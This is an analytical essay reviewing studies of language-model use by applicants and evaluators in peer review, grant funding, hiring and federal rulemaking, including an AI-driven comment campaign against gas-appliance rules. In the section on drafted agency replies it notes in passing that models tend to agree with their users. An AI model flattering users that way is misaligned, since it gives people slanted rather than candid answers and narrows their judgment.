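At *Organization Science*, Gartenberg and colleagues found no clear link between AI writing in a paper's reviews and its chance of rejection, and they think editors probably ignored such reviews. But their estimate is imprecise. Going from fully human to fully AI-written reviews could have lowered the rejection rate by 9 percentage points or raised it by 15. (A randomised trial at ICML 2026, reported by Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, found almost no effect on decisions, but it compared rules about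 using models and many reviewers broke them.)

An editor who reads each review closely can disregard an empty one, but a chair who starts from an average score has already counted it. This might explain the apparent difference between the conference and the journal, if it is real. The journal's analysis treats AI writing in the manuscript and in the reviews as separate influences and doesn't test whether the combination has its own effect, so it can't show whether two-sided use changes decisions.

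## Grants and hiring: what changed after applicants adopted models

Funders and employers rarely publish the applications they reject or disclose how they read the rest, so researchers have less data on grants and hiring than on conference papers. Most studies compare applications and outcomes before and after applicants could use language models, or compare heavier users with lighter ones. Either design can show what changed on the applicants' side, but usually not whether a model also read the applications, which Pagan and colleagues controlled in their laboratory pairings. In the four-cell table, these studies compare the top row with the bottom row without separating the two columns.

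### Proposals that resemble last year's awards

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, obtained confidential grant proposals, including rejected ones, from two large US universities. About 1,600 had gone to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and 4,100 to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), with start dates from 2021 to 2025. They added the public abstracts of all awards the two agencies made over the same period, about 131,000 in total. They used each abstract's vocabulary to estimate the share of its sentences that a model had written or altered. From 2023, the abstracts fell into two groups, one with a share near zero and the other around 10–15%.

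The researchers measured how unusual each project was by calculating the average embedding distance between its abstract and everything the same agency had funded the year before. Projects with more model-generated text were closer to those earlier awards. An increase from the 25th to the 75th percentile of model use was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about 5 percentile points among NSF awards and 4 among NIH awards. If 100 NSF awards were ranked from most typical to most unusual, a drop of that size would move an award from 50th place to about 45th. The confidential proposals showed the same pattern. Because the analysis compares projects by the same investigator, the pattern doesn't simply reflect adventurous researchers avoiding chatbots.

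Style alone can change embeddings, as the letters about the foundry showed. Qian and colleagues tested this by having GPT-3.5 turn 6,000 abstracts from 2021 into bullet points and then back into prose. The wording changed a good deal, but on average the new versions were almost exactly as far from the previous year's awards as the originals. This suggests that the later proposals converged in content as well as style. However, the test compares averages, so it could miss unusual abstracts becoming more typical if typical ones became less so.

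Even if the content converged, models may not have caused it. An investigator might use a chatbot for a routine continuation of a funded project and write a risky new proposal by hand. The routine proposal would contain more model-written text and be more similar to earlier awards, even though the chatbot did not influence the choice of project. Comparing proposals by the same investigator can't remove this problem, and Qian and colleagues describe their results as correlations.

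The result also depends somewhat on how Qian and colleagues measured model use. They first used text from GPT-3.5 as their reference for model writing, then repeated the analysis with three other models. With Gemini as the reference, the link between model use and distinctiveness was no longer statistically significant. They think this is because few researchers were using Gemini at the time, which is plausible.

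Vocabulary is becoming a less reliable sign of model use. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, counted words and phrases that models overuse in 221,425 funded abstracts. After ChatGPT's release, their frequency rose by 52% at NSF, 27% at NIH and 54% at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). By 2026 it had fallen well below its peak at NSF and UKRI but was still rising at NIH. Researchers funded by NSF and UKRI may be using models less, but they may also be using newer models that avoid these words, or editing the words out.

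### Funding at NIH and NSF

At NIH, the same step from lighter to heavier model use was associated with about a 4-percentage-point higher chance of funding. At NSF, Qian and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. They had fewer than half as many proposals there, so a gain of that size would have been harder to detect. NIH awards with more model text also led to about 5% more papers in the first year or two, but no detectable increase in highly cited papers.

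It would be easy to conclude that NIH's reviewers prefer model-written prose, or that models are helping them review. But the study has no data on how reviewers read the proposals. Qian and colleagues suggest that NIH may reward safe, feasible projects, and they call this speculation. Investigators may also have put more work of every kind, including work with a chatbot, into the proposals they expected to win. (The period mostly predates NIH's July 2025 statement that applications "substantially developed by AI" don't count as applicants' original work.)

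NSF proposals moved closer to earlier awards without any detectable gain in funding. Petitioners' ideas can apparently converge even where deciders don't reward it.

### Why an easy letter tells an employer less

Studies of hiring have instead mostly examined whether an application still helps the employer tell good candidates from bad ones. Economists call a feature of an application a *signal* if the effort or expense of producing it reveals something about the applicant. Michael Spence set out the theory in 1973, with education as the main example.

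Suppose half the applicants for a programming job are able. An able programmer understands the job post quickly and can write a tailored letter in 10 minutes, while a weak one needs 40. Either would spend up to 20 minutes for a better chance of getting the job. So the able programmers write tailored letters, and the weak ones send a stock letter. An employer who picks anyone with a tailored letter always gets an able programmer, even if nothing in the letter proves ability.

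A chatbot then cuts the time needed to write a tailored letter to one minute for everybody. All the applicants send one, and an employer who picks an applicant at random gets an able programmer half the time. The letters are no worse than before, and each able programmer has saved nine minutes, but the employer has lost the information that the extra effort used to provide.

The theory applies only if writing a letter takes some applicants more effort than others. If it took everyone 10 minutes, everyone would write one and readers would learn nothing about ability from it, whether or not applicants used a chatbot.

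### Letters on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this theory on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a short letter and a price. Their data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a Llama model to score each letter from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely it addressed the job, and treated near-copies of a worker's other letters as not tailored. They also measured how long each worker took to apply after opening the job post. Most of the later figures in the table come from jobs posted after late March 2024.

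| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average letter score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Average time spent | 1.5 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Price cut that helps as much as a clearly better letter | $26 | $15 |
| Higher chance of a five-star result per extra point | 1.7 percentage points | None |

Before ChatGPT, a "clearly better" letter, meaning one that scored one standard deviation higher, raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as asking for $26 less, when the average price was about $149. Employers had good reason to value these letters, because hired workers whose letters scored higher were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, though that link later disappeared.

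Hired workers who had spent longer on their application were still more likely to do well, by about as much as before. But employers can't see the time spent, and they could no longer infer it reliably from the letters. Among letters written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took less time scored higher.

A language model produced the letter scores, and it may favour model-written text. Galdin and Silbert compared some of its scores with those of human readers and found that they differed from a reader's scores no more than two readers' scores differed from each other. They also used separate questions with defined answers, which tends to limit such favouritism.

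They then used the data from before ChatGPT to simulate a market in which letters carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth in ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to need a higher price to make a job worthwhile, so they were at a disadvantage when employers had little besides price to judge them by. Reputation scores and other visible characteristics were a poor substitute for letters because they explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

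The 19% is a prediction about an extreme case, whereas employers on the real platform still gave letters some weight. The simulated employers also couldn't respond with a trial task or some other new test. Even in the simulation, the total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1%, since employers paid less for the weaker workers they hired. In the real data, the share of jobs that led to a hire was about 3% lower after ChatGPT, and the completion rate was 1% lower. However, chatbots may have made the coding easier, which could have hidden some poor hiring choices.

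### One worker's gain and the market's loss

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened when Freelancer.com introduced its AI cover letter tool in April 2023. Workers on higher-priced membership plans could generate a tailored letter with one click, and employers couldn't see who had done so. Using 5 million letters for programming and marketing jobs, they compared how results changed for workers with and without access to the tool.

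Using the tool made letters 1.36 standard deviations more similar to the job post. It also added 3.6 percentage points to the average 7% chance that an employer would contact the worker. This second estimate is uncertain because it was significant only at the 10% level and the effect faded after two months. GPT-4 had also come out a month before the tool, which makes the tool's effect harder to isolate.

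Workers who had already written well-tailored letters gained least from the tool, and their letters improved about half as much as the weakest writers' did. Across the market, the correlation between tailoring and being contacted fell by 51%, and the correlation with getting an offer fell by 79%. An individual could therefore benefit from the tool while everyone's letters, including those written by hand, became less useful as evidence.

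Employers began to rely slightly more on workers' review scores, and the correlation between those scores and being contacted rose by 5%. This could protect employers from bad choices, but it favours established workers over newcomers with no reviews. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, interviewing or job completion.

Lending may work similarly. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age*, a study of loan applications, estimates that borrowers' use of ChatGPT would more than double the share of bad borrowers whom lenders approve (the false-positive rate) if lenders didn't change how they decide. The damage is smaller when lenders adapt.

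The two Freelancer.com studies examine the same market, so they don't independently confirm each other. Their letters are also unusually short, at around 90 words before ChatGPT. A grant proposal contains a research plan that experts can judge directly, and reviewers know the applicant's record, so a funder probably loses less when effort no longer works as a signal.

### Better letters without more interviews

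In *Labor Market Signals*, a 2024 experiment, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues had 137 students at two Dutch universities write cover letters for entry-level jobs at Philips, PwC, Rabobank and VodafoneZiggo. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and received a short lesson on prompting. Recruiters from the firms then judged the letters without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

ChatGPT raised the letters' quality by a little over 0.2 standard deviations, with the largest gains for weaker applicants. But recruiters were no more likely to say they would interview applicants who had used it. The improvements came mostly in standard parts such as the introduction and conclusion, while recruiters cared most about motivation and clarity. Students repeatedly asked ChatGPT for help explaining their motivation, but this section didn't improve significantly. ChatGPT cut grammatical errors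 by 39% but also introduced longer words, and recruiters rated the letters no clearer overall.

The experiment had only 137 applicants, so it could have missed a modest effect on interviews. Still, it suggests that a model adds little when the reader wants something only the applicant knows.

In a second experiment, 401 recruiters judged some of the same letters. Some recruiters saw labels showing which letters involved ChatGPT, and others knew only that some did. The labels made no difference on average, but recruiters who saw them rated the best human-written letters higher and were more likely to want to interview their writers. Recruiters without labels identified the letters involving ChatGPT no better than chance, so a good writer can't count on getting credit for writing without it. Using a model of the job market based on these results, Abbas Nejad and colleagues estimate that applicants'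 use of language models reduces the market's efficiency by up to 0.8%.

### When employers write with a model

Job posts are signals too, because a long, detailed post suggests that the employer is serious. In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton (2025) report an experiment in which an online job platform offered randomly chosen employers a model-written first draft of their post. These employers were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but the number of matches did not increase.

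According to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*, the posts written with AI were 15% less likely to lead to a hire. The two percentages roughly cancel out, since

1.19 × 0.85 = 1.01

Many of the additional posts came from employers with little intention of hiring. In the control group, employers who spent more time on a post tended to write more and attract more applicants. The AI drafts were all about the same length, so applicants could no longer use length to judge how serious an employer was.

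The posts also became less informative. An earlier version of the study, *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024), describes an employer who wanted an Excel database showing how often a search term appeared in certain business media. The model's draft repeated the request and added requirements such as "attention to detail" and "time management skills". Posts by employers with access to the model were also more alike, as measured by embeddings, than posts by employers without it.

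Three-quarters of the employers chose to receive a draft, and most of them accepted it without edits. This saved them time, but Wiles and Horton estimate that the time jobseekers wasted was worth about six times as much per post. The experiment used GPT-3.5 in mid-2023. A newer model that asked employers for the missing details might produce better posts, but it wouldn't deter people who don't intend to hire from posting.

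### An experiment with the opposite result

In *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires*, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025) report a field experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers on an online labour market. Those who received algorithmic help with writing their résumés were 8% more likely to get hired. If good writing had been a signal of ability, employers should have been less satisfied with these workers, but the researchers found no evidence that they were.

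They argue that good writing helps employers see abilities that applicants already have. A programmer may have the right experience but describe it so badly that the employer misses it. Correcting the text then gives the employer more information about the programmer, even though it hides how well the programmer writes.

This experiment dates from 2021, and its tool could suggest corrections to text that jobseekers had already written but couldn't write a tailored letter from a job post. Abbas Nejad and colleagues point out other differences from their own experiment. The résumés were about 70 words long and described work experience, and only a fifth of the jobseekers came from English-speaking countries. Without help, the jobseekers had a spelling and grammar error rate of 8.0%, compared with 2.8% for the Dutch students, so they had much more to gain from corrections.

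The 8% gain is also measured against jobseekers who were competing for the same kinds of jobs without the tool. Some of the gain may have come from those jobseekers losing out, and it could shrink if everyone used the tool.

### When help makes candidates easier to tell apart

The opposing results can be reconciled by separating two effects of a writing tool. It can change the average gap between able and weak applicants' letters, and it can change the amount of noise in them. Noise here means differences unrelated to ability, such as awkward grammar from a programmer writing in a second language.

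Suppose able applicants' letters score g points higher on average, and noise in each letter follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. The chance that a random able applicant outscores a random weak one is

Φ(g / (s√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. These invented numbers show how the two effects interact:

| What the tool does | Gap (g) | Noise (s) | Able applicant scores higher |
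|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 2 | 2 | 76% |
| Helps weak applicants more | 1 | 2 | 64% |
| Helps able applicants more | 3 | 2 | 86% |
| Removes distracting errors | 2 | 1 | 92% |
| Helps weak applicants more and removes errors | 1 | 1 | 76% |

If a tool improved every letter equally and employers knew everyone was using it, the first row would not change. Employers are worse off when the gap between stronger and weaker writers' letters shrinks faster than the noise. The Freelancer.com tool narrowed the gap by helping weaker writers most, while the résumé corrections may mainly have reduced noise.

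*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) presents a formal model of how AI tools change the gap between experts' and non-experts' pitches. In the model, a tool improves screening if it helps experts much more than non-experts. It can also improve screening if it helps non-experts so much more that their pitches become clearly better than the experts', because evaluators could then treat a weaker pitch as a sign of expertise, but this case is unlikely. Between these extremes, the tool makes screening less accurate.

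Cowgill and colleagues tested the theory with 343 people who wrote pitches for a job or a start-up, both in a field they knew and in one they didn't. Each person wrote first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people with relevant experience, who were told which pitches involved ChatGPT, estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert. Non-experts gained slightly more from ChatGPT overall, though the evidence for this difference was weak, and the pitches became more uniform in quality. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, experts gained more and screening improved. The researchers suggest that knowing the field's vocabulary helped these experts direct the model.

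Across all writers, ChatGPT increased screening errors by a reported 4–9%. The lower figure measures how uncertain the evaluators were, and the higher one comes from the logarithm of their squared errors. The average squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could be chance. Answering "50% likely" every time would have produced an error of 0.25, lower than the evaluators' error with or without ChatGPT. The pitches were therefore a weak signal even without ChatGPT, so there was little accuracy to lose.

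The same tool could help one group of applicants to a public office and hide differences within another. A benefits office that wants to know what happened to a claimant should welcome corrections that make the account easier to follow. Such corrections could do more harm to a fellowship committee that uses an essay to judge how well candidates write, because they could hide differences in writing ability.

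### A hiring round with models on both sides

*Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) reports a hiring experiment in which both applicants and evaluators used language models. The experiment involved a non-profit that places graduates as teachers in rural schools in Ghana. In spring 2023, 697 eligible applicants each wrote six essays. Pangram, a detector of model-written text, flagged at least one essay from about 60% of them and none of the essays from the year before ChatGPT.

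A person and GPT-4 each graded every essay from 1 to 5, and chance determined whose grades decided who got an interview. Human and GPT-4 grades can therefore be compared on the same essays, both human-written and model-written. GPT-4 graded human-written essays about 0.67 points higher than people did, and this gap was about 0.17 points larger for model-written essays. The extra 0.17 points is an interaction between model writing and model grading, which is the kind of evidence needed to show an effect specific to using models on both sides.

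Human graders also gave model-written essays higher marks than the others, at first by about as much as GPT-4 did. As they graded more applications, they marked these essays less generously, although the official criteria didn't mention AI use. Much of the interaction therefore seems to come from a change in the human graders, so it doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4 was unusual in favoring model text.

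GPT-4's grades led to better results. The organisation hired 15% of applicants when people graded the essays alone, and about 11 percentage points more when GPT-4 graded them. This was partly because GPT-4 let more people through to the interview, and the organisation leaves places empty if it can't find enough good candidates. But even among the 50 or so applicants ranked highest by each method, GPT-4's picks were about 17 percentage points more likely to receive an offer. The interviewers didn't know who had graded the essays.

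Giving human graders GPT-4's recommendations did not significantly improve hiring. When graders initially disagreed with GPT-4, they kept a different grade in 81% of cases, and they overruled it more often for model-written essays. These results come from one organisation in the first months after ChatGPT became popular, and applicants have since had time to learn what gets a high grade from such a model. Still, the essays had some use for choosing teachers even when both applicants and graders used models.

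Model-written essays were 55% less likely to include specific information, such as the applicant's university, and their embeddings formed tighter clusters. GPT-4 apparently still found enough differences between applicants to rank them well.

### Losing a signal and losing an argument

Letters can become less useful for judging applicants without becoming more alike. On Freelancer.com, letters became more tailored to each job just as they stopped showing who would do it well. Conversely, if every grant applicant proposed the same experiment but had to write the proposal unaided, a reviewer could still learn who understood the method best, though the funder would have only one idea to consider.

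A funder chooses both researchers and a range of projects, so it needs information about each. Better interviews or track records might help it identify the strongest researchers, but they wouldn't recover an unusual idea that nobody submitted. Galdin and Silbert's results are a reason to worry about identifying strong researchers, and Qian and colleagues' results are a reason to worry about losing unusual ideas.

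In rulemaking, variety usually matters more than effort. A resident's report of dust from the foundry on Tuesday nights is just as relevant to the testing schedule whether she spent a minute or an evening on her letter. The EPA can send an inspector to check her report, whereas an employer often can't check a programmer's ability until the work begins. Effort can still show an agency how strongly people feel, and a busy official may use it to decide which letters to read closely.

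## Government offices: case reports, complaint volumes and legal analysis

The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law behind notice and comment, requires the EPA to deal with the resident's report. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, quotes the Act's main requirements. An agency must let people submit "written data, views, or arguments", consider them, and then publish a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. Building on this wording, courts may strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored a significant comment. Roughly, a comment is significant if it makes a point that, if correct, would give the agency a reason to change the rule.

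The Act doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, as two former federal officials note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026). If 10,000 people tell the EPA that late detection raises clean-up costs, the agency has one argument to answer, and another 10,000 copies of the same letter wouldn't change its legal duties. If one resident adds that the dust comes on Tuesday nights, the agency has a second point to answer. If a chatbot drafting that resident's comment left out the detail, the agency would have only the first argument to answer.

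Comments sometimes change rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 52 offices that write rules. According to Broughel, almost all reported that comments had led to at least some substantive change. The offices were describing their own work, and "at least some" could mean only a few changes, but commenters evidently have some influence that they would lose if agencies stopped reading comments.

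### One message in thousands of wordings

Mass commenting is older than language models. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites' traffic over others'. The commission received about 22 million comments, and Pew Research Center found that only about 1.3 million (6%) were unique. The New York Attorney General later concluded that nearly 18 million were fabricated. Pew's count doesn't measure fabrication, because real people can sign identical form letters and fabricated comments can have unique wording.

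Comment volumes were also rising before ChatGPT. On Regulations.gov, the website where most participating agencies collect comments, Marcum and Paine count an average of 46,000 published comments on rules a year in 2000–2007, 279,000 in 2008–2015 and 1.52 million in 2016–2025. ChatGPT existed for only about three of the last ten of those years, so it can't fully explain the increase. A small number of dockets (the public files for particular rules) attract huge organised responses, and these dockets have become more common.

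The comment totals that journalists quote can be wrong for simple reasons. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the public count. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes a test of this on one docket, where the count jumped from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on proposed changes to federal grant rules when the true figure was about 164,000.

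Language models make mass campaigns harder to recognise. When campaign letters are identical, a program can group the copies and a person can read just one. Older template software could vary a letter by swapping synonyms, but the sentence structure stayed the same, so a program could still detect it. A model can change the order, tone and length of every letter and add a different personal story to each.

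Suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments, 9,900 from a campaign with one argument and 100 from people writing for themselves. If a model has reworded every campaign comment, the agency's software has to group comments that are similar but not identical. Suppose it catches 95% of the campaign comments and wrongly groups 10% of the others with them.

| | Identical campaign letters | Reworded campaign letters |
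|---|---|---|
| Campaign letters left outside the group | 0 | 495 |
| Individual letters left outside the group | 100 | 90 |
| Individual letters hidden inside the group | 0 | 10 |

Staff now have 585 separate letters to read instead of 100, and most of them repeat the campaign's argument. Ten people's letters are in a pile that nobody will read. A stricter definition of "similar" would take some of those ten out of the pile but leave staff with more campaign letters to read. The letter from the resident beside the foundry is most likely to end up in the pile if her chatbot gave it the same phrasing as the campaign's.

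### Twenty thousand emails about gas appliances

The best-documented AI campaign targeted the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Canary Media reports that the district received more than 20,000 comments opposing rules to phase out gas-powered appliances, and that its board voted 7–5 against the rules in June 2025. A Los Angeles Times investigation, which Government Technology reprinted, used public records to trace the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". District staff corroborated the finding. A public affairs consultant with industry ties had hired the company.

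Staff then contacted a sample of the people named as senders. At least three replied that they hadn't written to the district or didn't know about the message, according to CleanTechnica (2026). These denials are good evidence that the campaign used some names without permission, but they don't show how often this happened among the other 20,000. CiviClick faces similar allegations in North Carolina over gas infrastructure.

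Using someone's name without permission does a different kind of harm from helping someone write. A legal argument is equally sound whether its sender is real or invented, but a report of dust on Tuesday nights is useful only if somebody saw the dust. If agencies start to suspect that eyewitnesses are made up, real residents will have more trouble getting officials to act on their reports.

It is less clear that the emails changed the vote. Planning Magazine describes them as "ultimately swaying" the decision, while the Los Angeles Times wrote only that many of them may have done so. The rules failed 7–5, so they needed two more yes votes for a majority. Showing that the campaign was decisive would require evidence of how two of the members who voted no would have voted without it, and they could have had other reasons, such as the cost to homeowners. Board members may also give more weight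 to the number of emails than would an EPA official who has to write a legal response to each argument.

This case also documents AI use on only one side. The reporting describes how the campaign used AI, while the district staff it mentions checked the emails by contacting people.

### When complaints multiply

People file complaints with the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau about banks, lenders and credit-reporting companies. Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, reports that complaints had risen fivefold by September 2026. Chen cites Chris Schmitz, an AI governance researcher, who attributes the rise to ordinary people with real grievances, many of whom had been put off by the forms and official language before chatbots.

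That explanation is plausible, but a rise in volume doesn't establish it. Chen gives no starting date for the fivefold increase, and other things could have contributed, such as companies that file disputes in bulk for customers or a real increase in credit report errors. To separate these causes, a researcher would need AI-text estimates for complaints before and after the rise.

Outcomes would also help explain a rise in complaints. Suppose an office used to receive 1,000 complaints, 200 of which won some relief, and now receives 5,000. If 1,000 of them win relief, the old forms were probably keeping out many people with good cases. If only 200 do, most of the extra complaints may have had little merit, or the people who rule on them may have stopped looking closely.

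Rising volume can also lead an office to use models itself. If staff have 20 minutes for each complaint, a fivefold increase in complaints leaves them four, and a tool that summarises complaints starts to look necessary. Complainants and offices can both end up using models this way without anyone planning it. Chen describes agencies rethinking how they sort incoming complaints, and also cites an analysis in *Nature* by Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon in which applications to a dozen research funders rose by 57% after 2022.

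Reports from other institutions mostly cover AI use by either applicants or decision-makers, not both. According to Chen, courts are receiving more AI-assisted filings from people without lawyers, and Australian parliamentary inquiries are receiving AI-generated submissions. Australian Senate president Sue Lines responded to concerns about errors by saying that committees test the information but the submitter is responsible for its accuracy. In US defence contracting, the evidence is about decision-makers. PubKGroup's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* quotes a notice in which Special Operations Command warned bidders that it "may employ AI" to summarise proposals, check whether they comply with the requirements and highlight strengths and weaknesses. Bidders may well use models too, but the notice isn't evidence that they do.

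### What agencies' models do

Federal agencies have begun to use models to analyze public comments. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has a generative AI tool that judges whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral on a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses agentic AI, which carries out several steps by itself, to sort comments into categories and detect their sentiment.

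Labels like these don't fit neatly with what the law requires. The foundry owner who supported quarterly testing only if one test took place in January would probably count as a supporter, but the agency has to answer the condition. The agency can use the labels to count supporters and opponents, but the Act doesn't require it to consider those totals. The labels are more useful if staff use them to find comments and then read those comments.

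Official inventories show that AI use is spreading, but not how much of it involves comments. The Department of Health and Human Services, the CDC's parent department, reported 447 active uses of AI for 2025, up from 271 the year before, according to Government Executive (2026). The Department of Energy reported 340 and the Department of Justice 314. These totals include uses ranging from data analysis to summarising text, so they don't show how many rules a model helped with. *Feds' Use Of AI In Permitting, Rulemaking Raises Concerns* (Rodriguez, 2025) reports that attorneys found it hard to learn why, how and when environmental agencies used AI tools.

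Some officials want models to write the rules as well. ProPublica obtained notes of a meeting about the Department of Transportation's plan to draft rules with Google's Gemini. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said at the meeting, "We want good enough." He also expected a draft to take no more than 20 minutes, according to *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo from Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes AI in rulemaking. One employee understood that the staff who now write rules would only proofread.

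If the department carries out this plan, a model could draft a proposed rule, a member of the public could ask a chatbot what is wrong with it, and another model could sort the objections. Models tend to make the same mistakes, so if Gemini missed a danger to wheelchair users when drafting a rule, a similar model might also miss it when helping a passenger write a comment.

Plans of this kind don't always achieve their goals. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) proposed using AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026. It promised to save "93% of Man Hours" and automate the analysis of comments. The wave of deregulation DOGE expected that autumn hadn't appeared when a post in the Yale Journal on Regulation reviewed the plan. DOGE staff also built a tool called SweetREX to find parts of regulations that no statute requires. Skerry reports that an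 advocacy group has sued four agencies for records about the tool.

In another case, the National Student Legal Defense Network sued the Department of Education in October 2025 to find out how much it used AI in rulemaking. The group says the department appeared to have used AI to review and answer public comments. That use would matter most to commenters, but so far it is only alleged.

### What a case report can establish

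A single well-documented case can prove that something happens. Members of the public can use chatbots, so the CDC's tool has almost certainly processed some comments that chatbots helped write. In the South Coast case, people denied sending messages that carried their names, which shows one way that mass commenting can go wrong.

Known cases are a poor guide to how common these practices are, because the ones that come to light are unusual. An agency that receives 20,000 emails is likely to ask where they came from, but a campaign that sent 200 varied letters might never attract a reporter. Decision-makers' use of language models becomes public mainly through inventories, leaks and lawsuits, which are more likely to reveal large programmes and controversial rules than an employee who pastes a comment into a chatbot. The Technology Policy Institute found little AI writing in two telecommunications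 proceedings, and most dockets may likewise look nothing like South Coast's.

Case reports are even weaker evidence about decisions, because they seldom show whether a mistake changed the outcome. Suppose the CDC's tool labels a comment "neutral" when the writer objects to the rule. The mistake matters if staff would otherwise have read the objection and changed the rule, but not if they read the comment anyway or had already rejected the same point.

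### Finding out whether a model was involved

In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, describes a practical problem for people who want to challenge an agency's use of AI in court. They have to know which rules involved AI, but agencies don't acknowledge its use in specific rules, and readers may not be able to detect it. The presumption of regularity in the title is the courts' practice of assuming that officials did their jobs properly unless there is evidence that they didn't.

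In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher argues that the Act may already entitle the public to some of this information. Courts have long required agencies to reveal the important facts behind a proposed rule. An agency that relies on a computer model, such as a simulation of air pollution, must also explain the model's assumptions and methods. This principle would apply fairly well to a language model that estimated a rule's costs, but probably not to one that corrected the grammar in a reply. Ascher accepts that the existing duties may not cover every use.

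Ascher suggests that people use comments on a proposed rule to ask whether the agency used AI, which product and prompts it used, what text the product generated and how staff checked it. The agency may not have to hand over everything, but it probably has to give a reasoned answer to the legal arguments for disclosure. Ascher's organisation, Governing for Impact, sent such a comment about a proposed rule on federal employees.

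Some former officials warn that courts could overturn rules because agencies used AI. The concern in Lee's report is that agencies must make reasoned decisions, while nobody can generally explain how an AI system reached its conclusion. Nobody can directly observe a civil servant's reasoning either, and courts mostly examine the agency's published reasons and the evidence in its file. A court might not care what had sorted the resident's letter if the EPA properly answered her point about Tuesday nights. Without an answer, the rule would be at risk whether a model or an employee had missed the point.

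Poor work can go unnoticed even when the answer is published. Skerry warns that a model may rely on material from outside the rulemaking file, and that checking its output, including what it has left out, could take longer than doing the job by hand. How long checking takes depends heavily on the task. Confirming that a quoted comment is genuine takes seconds, but confirming that a summary of 50,000 comments has missed nothing important could mean reading all of them.

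### Writing as a stand-in for thinking

In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida raises a problem that would remain even if models wrote good answers. The Act dates from a time when an agency could answer a comment only if somebody read it and wrote a reply, so the reply was evidence that someone at the agency had engaged with the criticism. People also often notice flaws in a decision when they have to explain it. A model can write the reply without anyone engaging with the criticism.

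Aida imagines that the housing department uses AI to draft a notice revoking a regulation, analyse the comments and write the final responses, with a person reviewing each draft. The process might look better to the public than before, because more people would get individual replies. Yet it's possible that nobody would have read even the best comments in full or discussed them with a colleague. An individual reply would no longer be a good signal that someone had considered the comment, just as tailored letters lost their value as a signal on Freelancer.com.

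Officials often become attached to a proposal long before the comments arrive, so the replies they write themselves may also be a formality. But Aida argues that writing a defence of a weak position can still change the writer's mind, and that a machine-written first draft removes this opportunity. Models also tend to agree with their users, so even a neutral prompt could produce a more closed-minded reply than a person would write.

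This is a reasonable account of how writing can work, but Aida supports it with analogies, and nobody has measured how often officials change their minds while drafting replies. How officials use the time they save also matters. An EPA engineer might learn more about the dust from two days of visiting foundries than from two days of drafting, but she would probably learn less if the agency instead doubled the number of rules she handled.

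In Aida's worst case, commenters use models too, and the whole process becomes machines "speaking" with machines. Using models on both sides makes it possible to leave people out, but doesn't require it. The process would be a pretence if the people at each end contributed nothing, but much less of one if the resident told her chatbot about Tuesday nights and the agency's model sent the passage to an engineer who read it.

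Her argument gives even people who think rulemaking is too slow a reason for concern, because if AI makes the procedures easier to follow, Congress has less reason to simplify them. Agencies could then perform all the old steps with less benefit from each. Aida doesn't want to keep the steps for their own sake. If models eventually help decide what rules should contain, she expects technical checks, such as benchmark tests and expert review of the code, to work better than replies to comments. For now, she wants people to stay closely involved and agencies to disclose when they use AI, and perhaps which models and prompts they use.

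### Whether capable agencies would be more open

Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, is more hopeful. Broughel summarises and responds to his case. Caputo describes bureaucracy as the way a society perceives, reasons, decides and remembers on a large scale. He argues that powerful AI could improve all of these functions and make agencies "scrutable", meaning that outsiders could follow how they reached a decision.

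Broughel, an economist, replies that this assumes agencies publish the reasoning they actually used. If officials settle a rule privately and then justify it, a better writing tool improves the justification without changing the rule. An agency that wanted to help small foundries could publish a detailed answer to each of 10,000 comments without reconsidering the testing schedule. Broughel thinks Caputo's account of what agencies can do leaves out officials' incentives.

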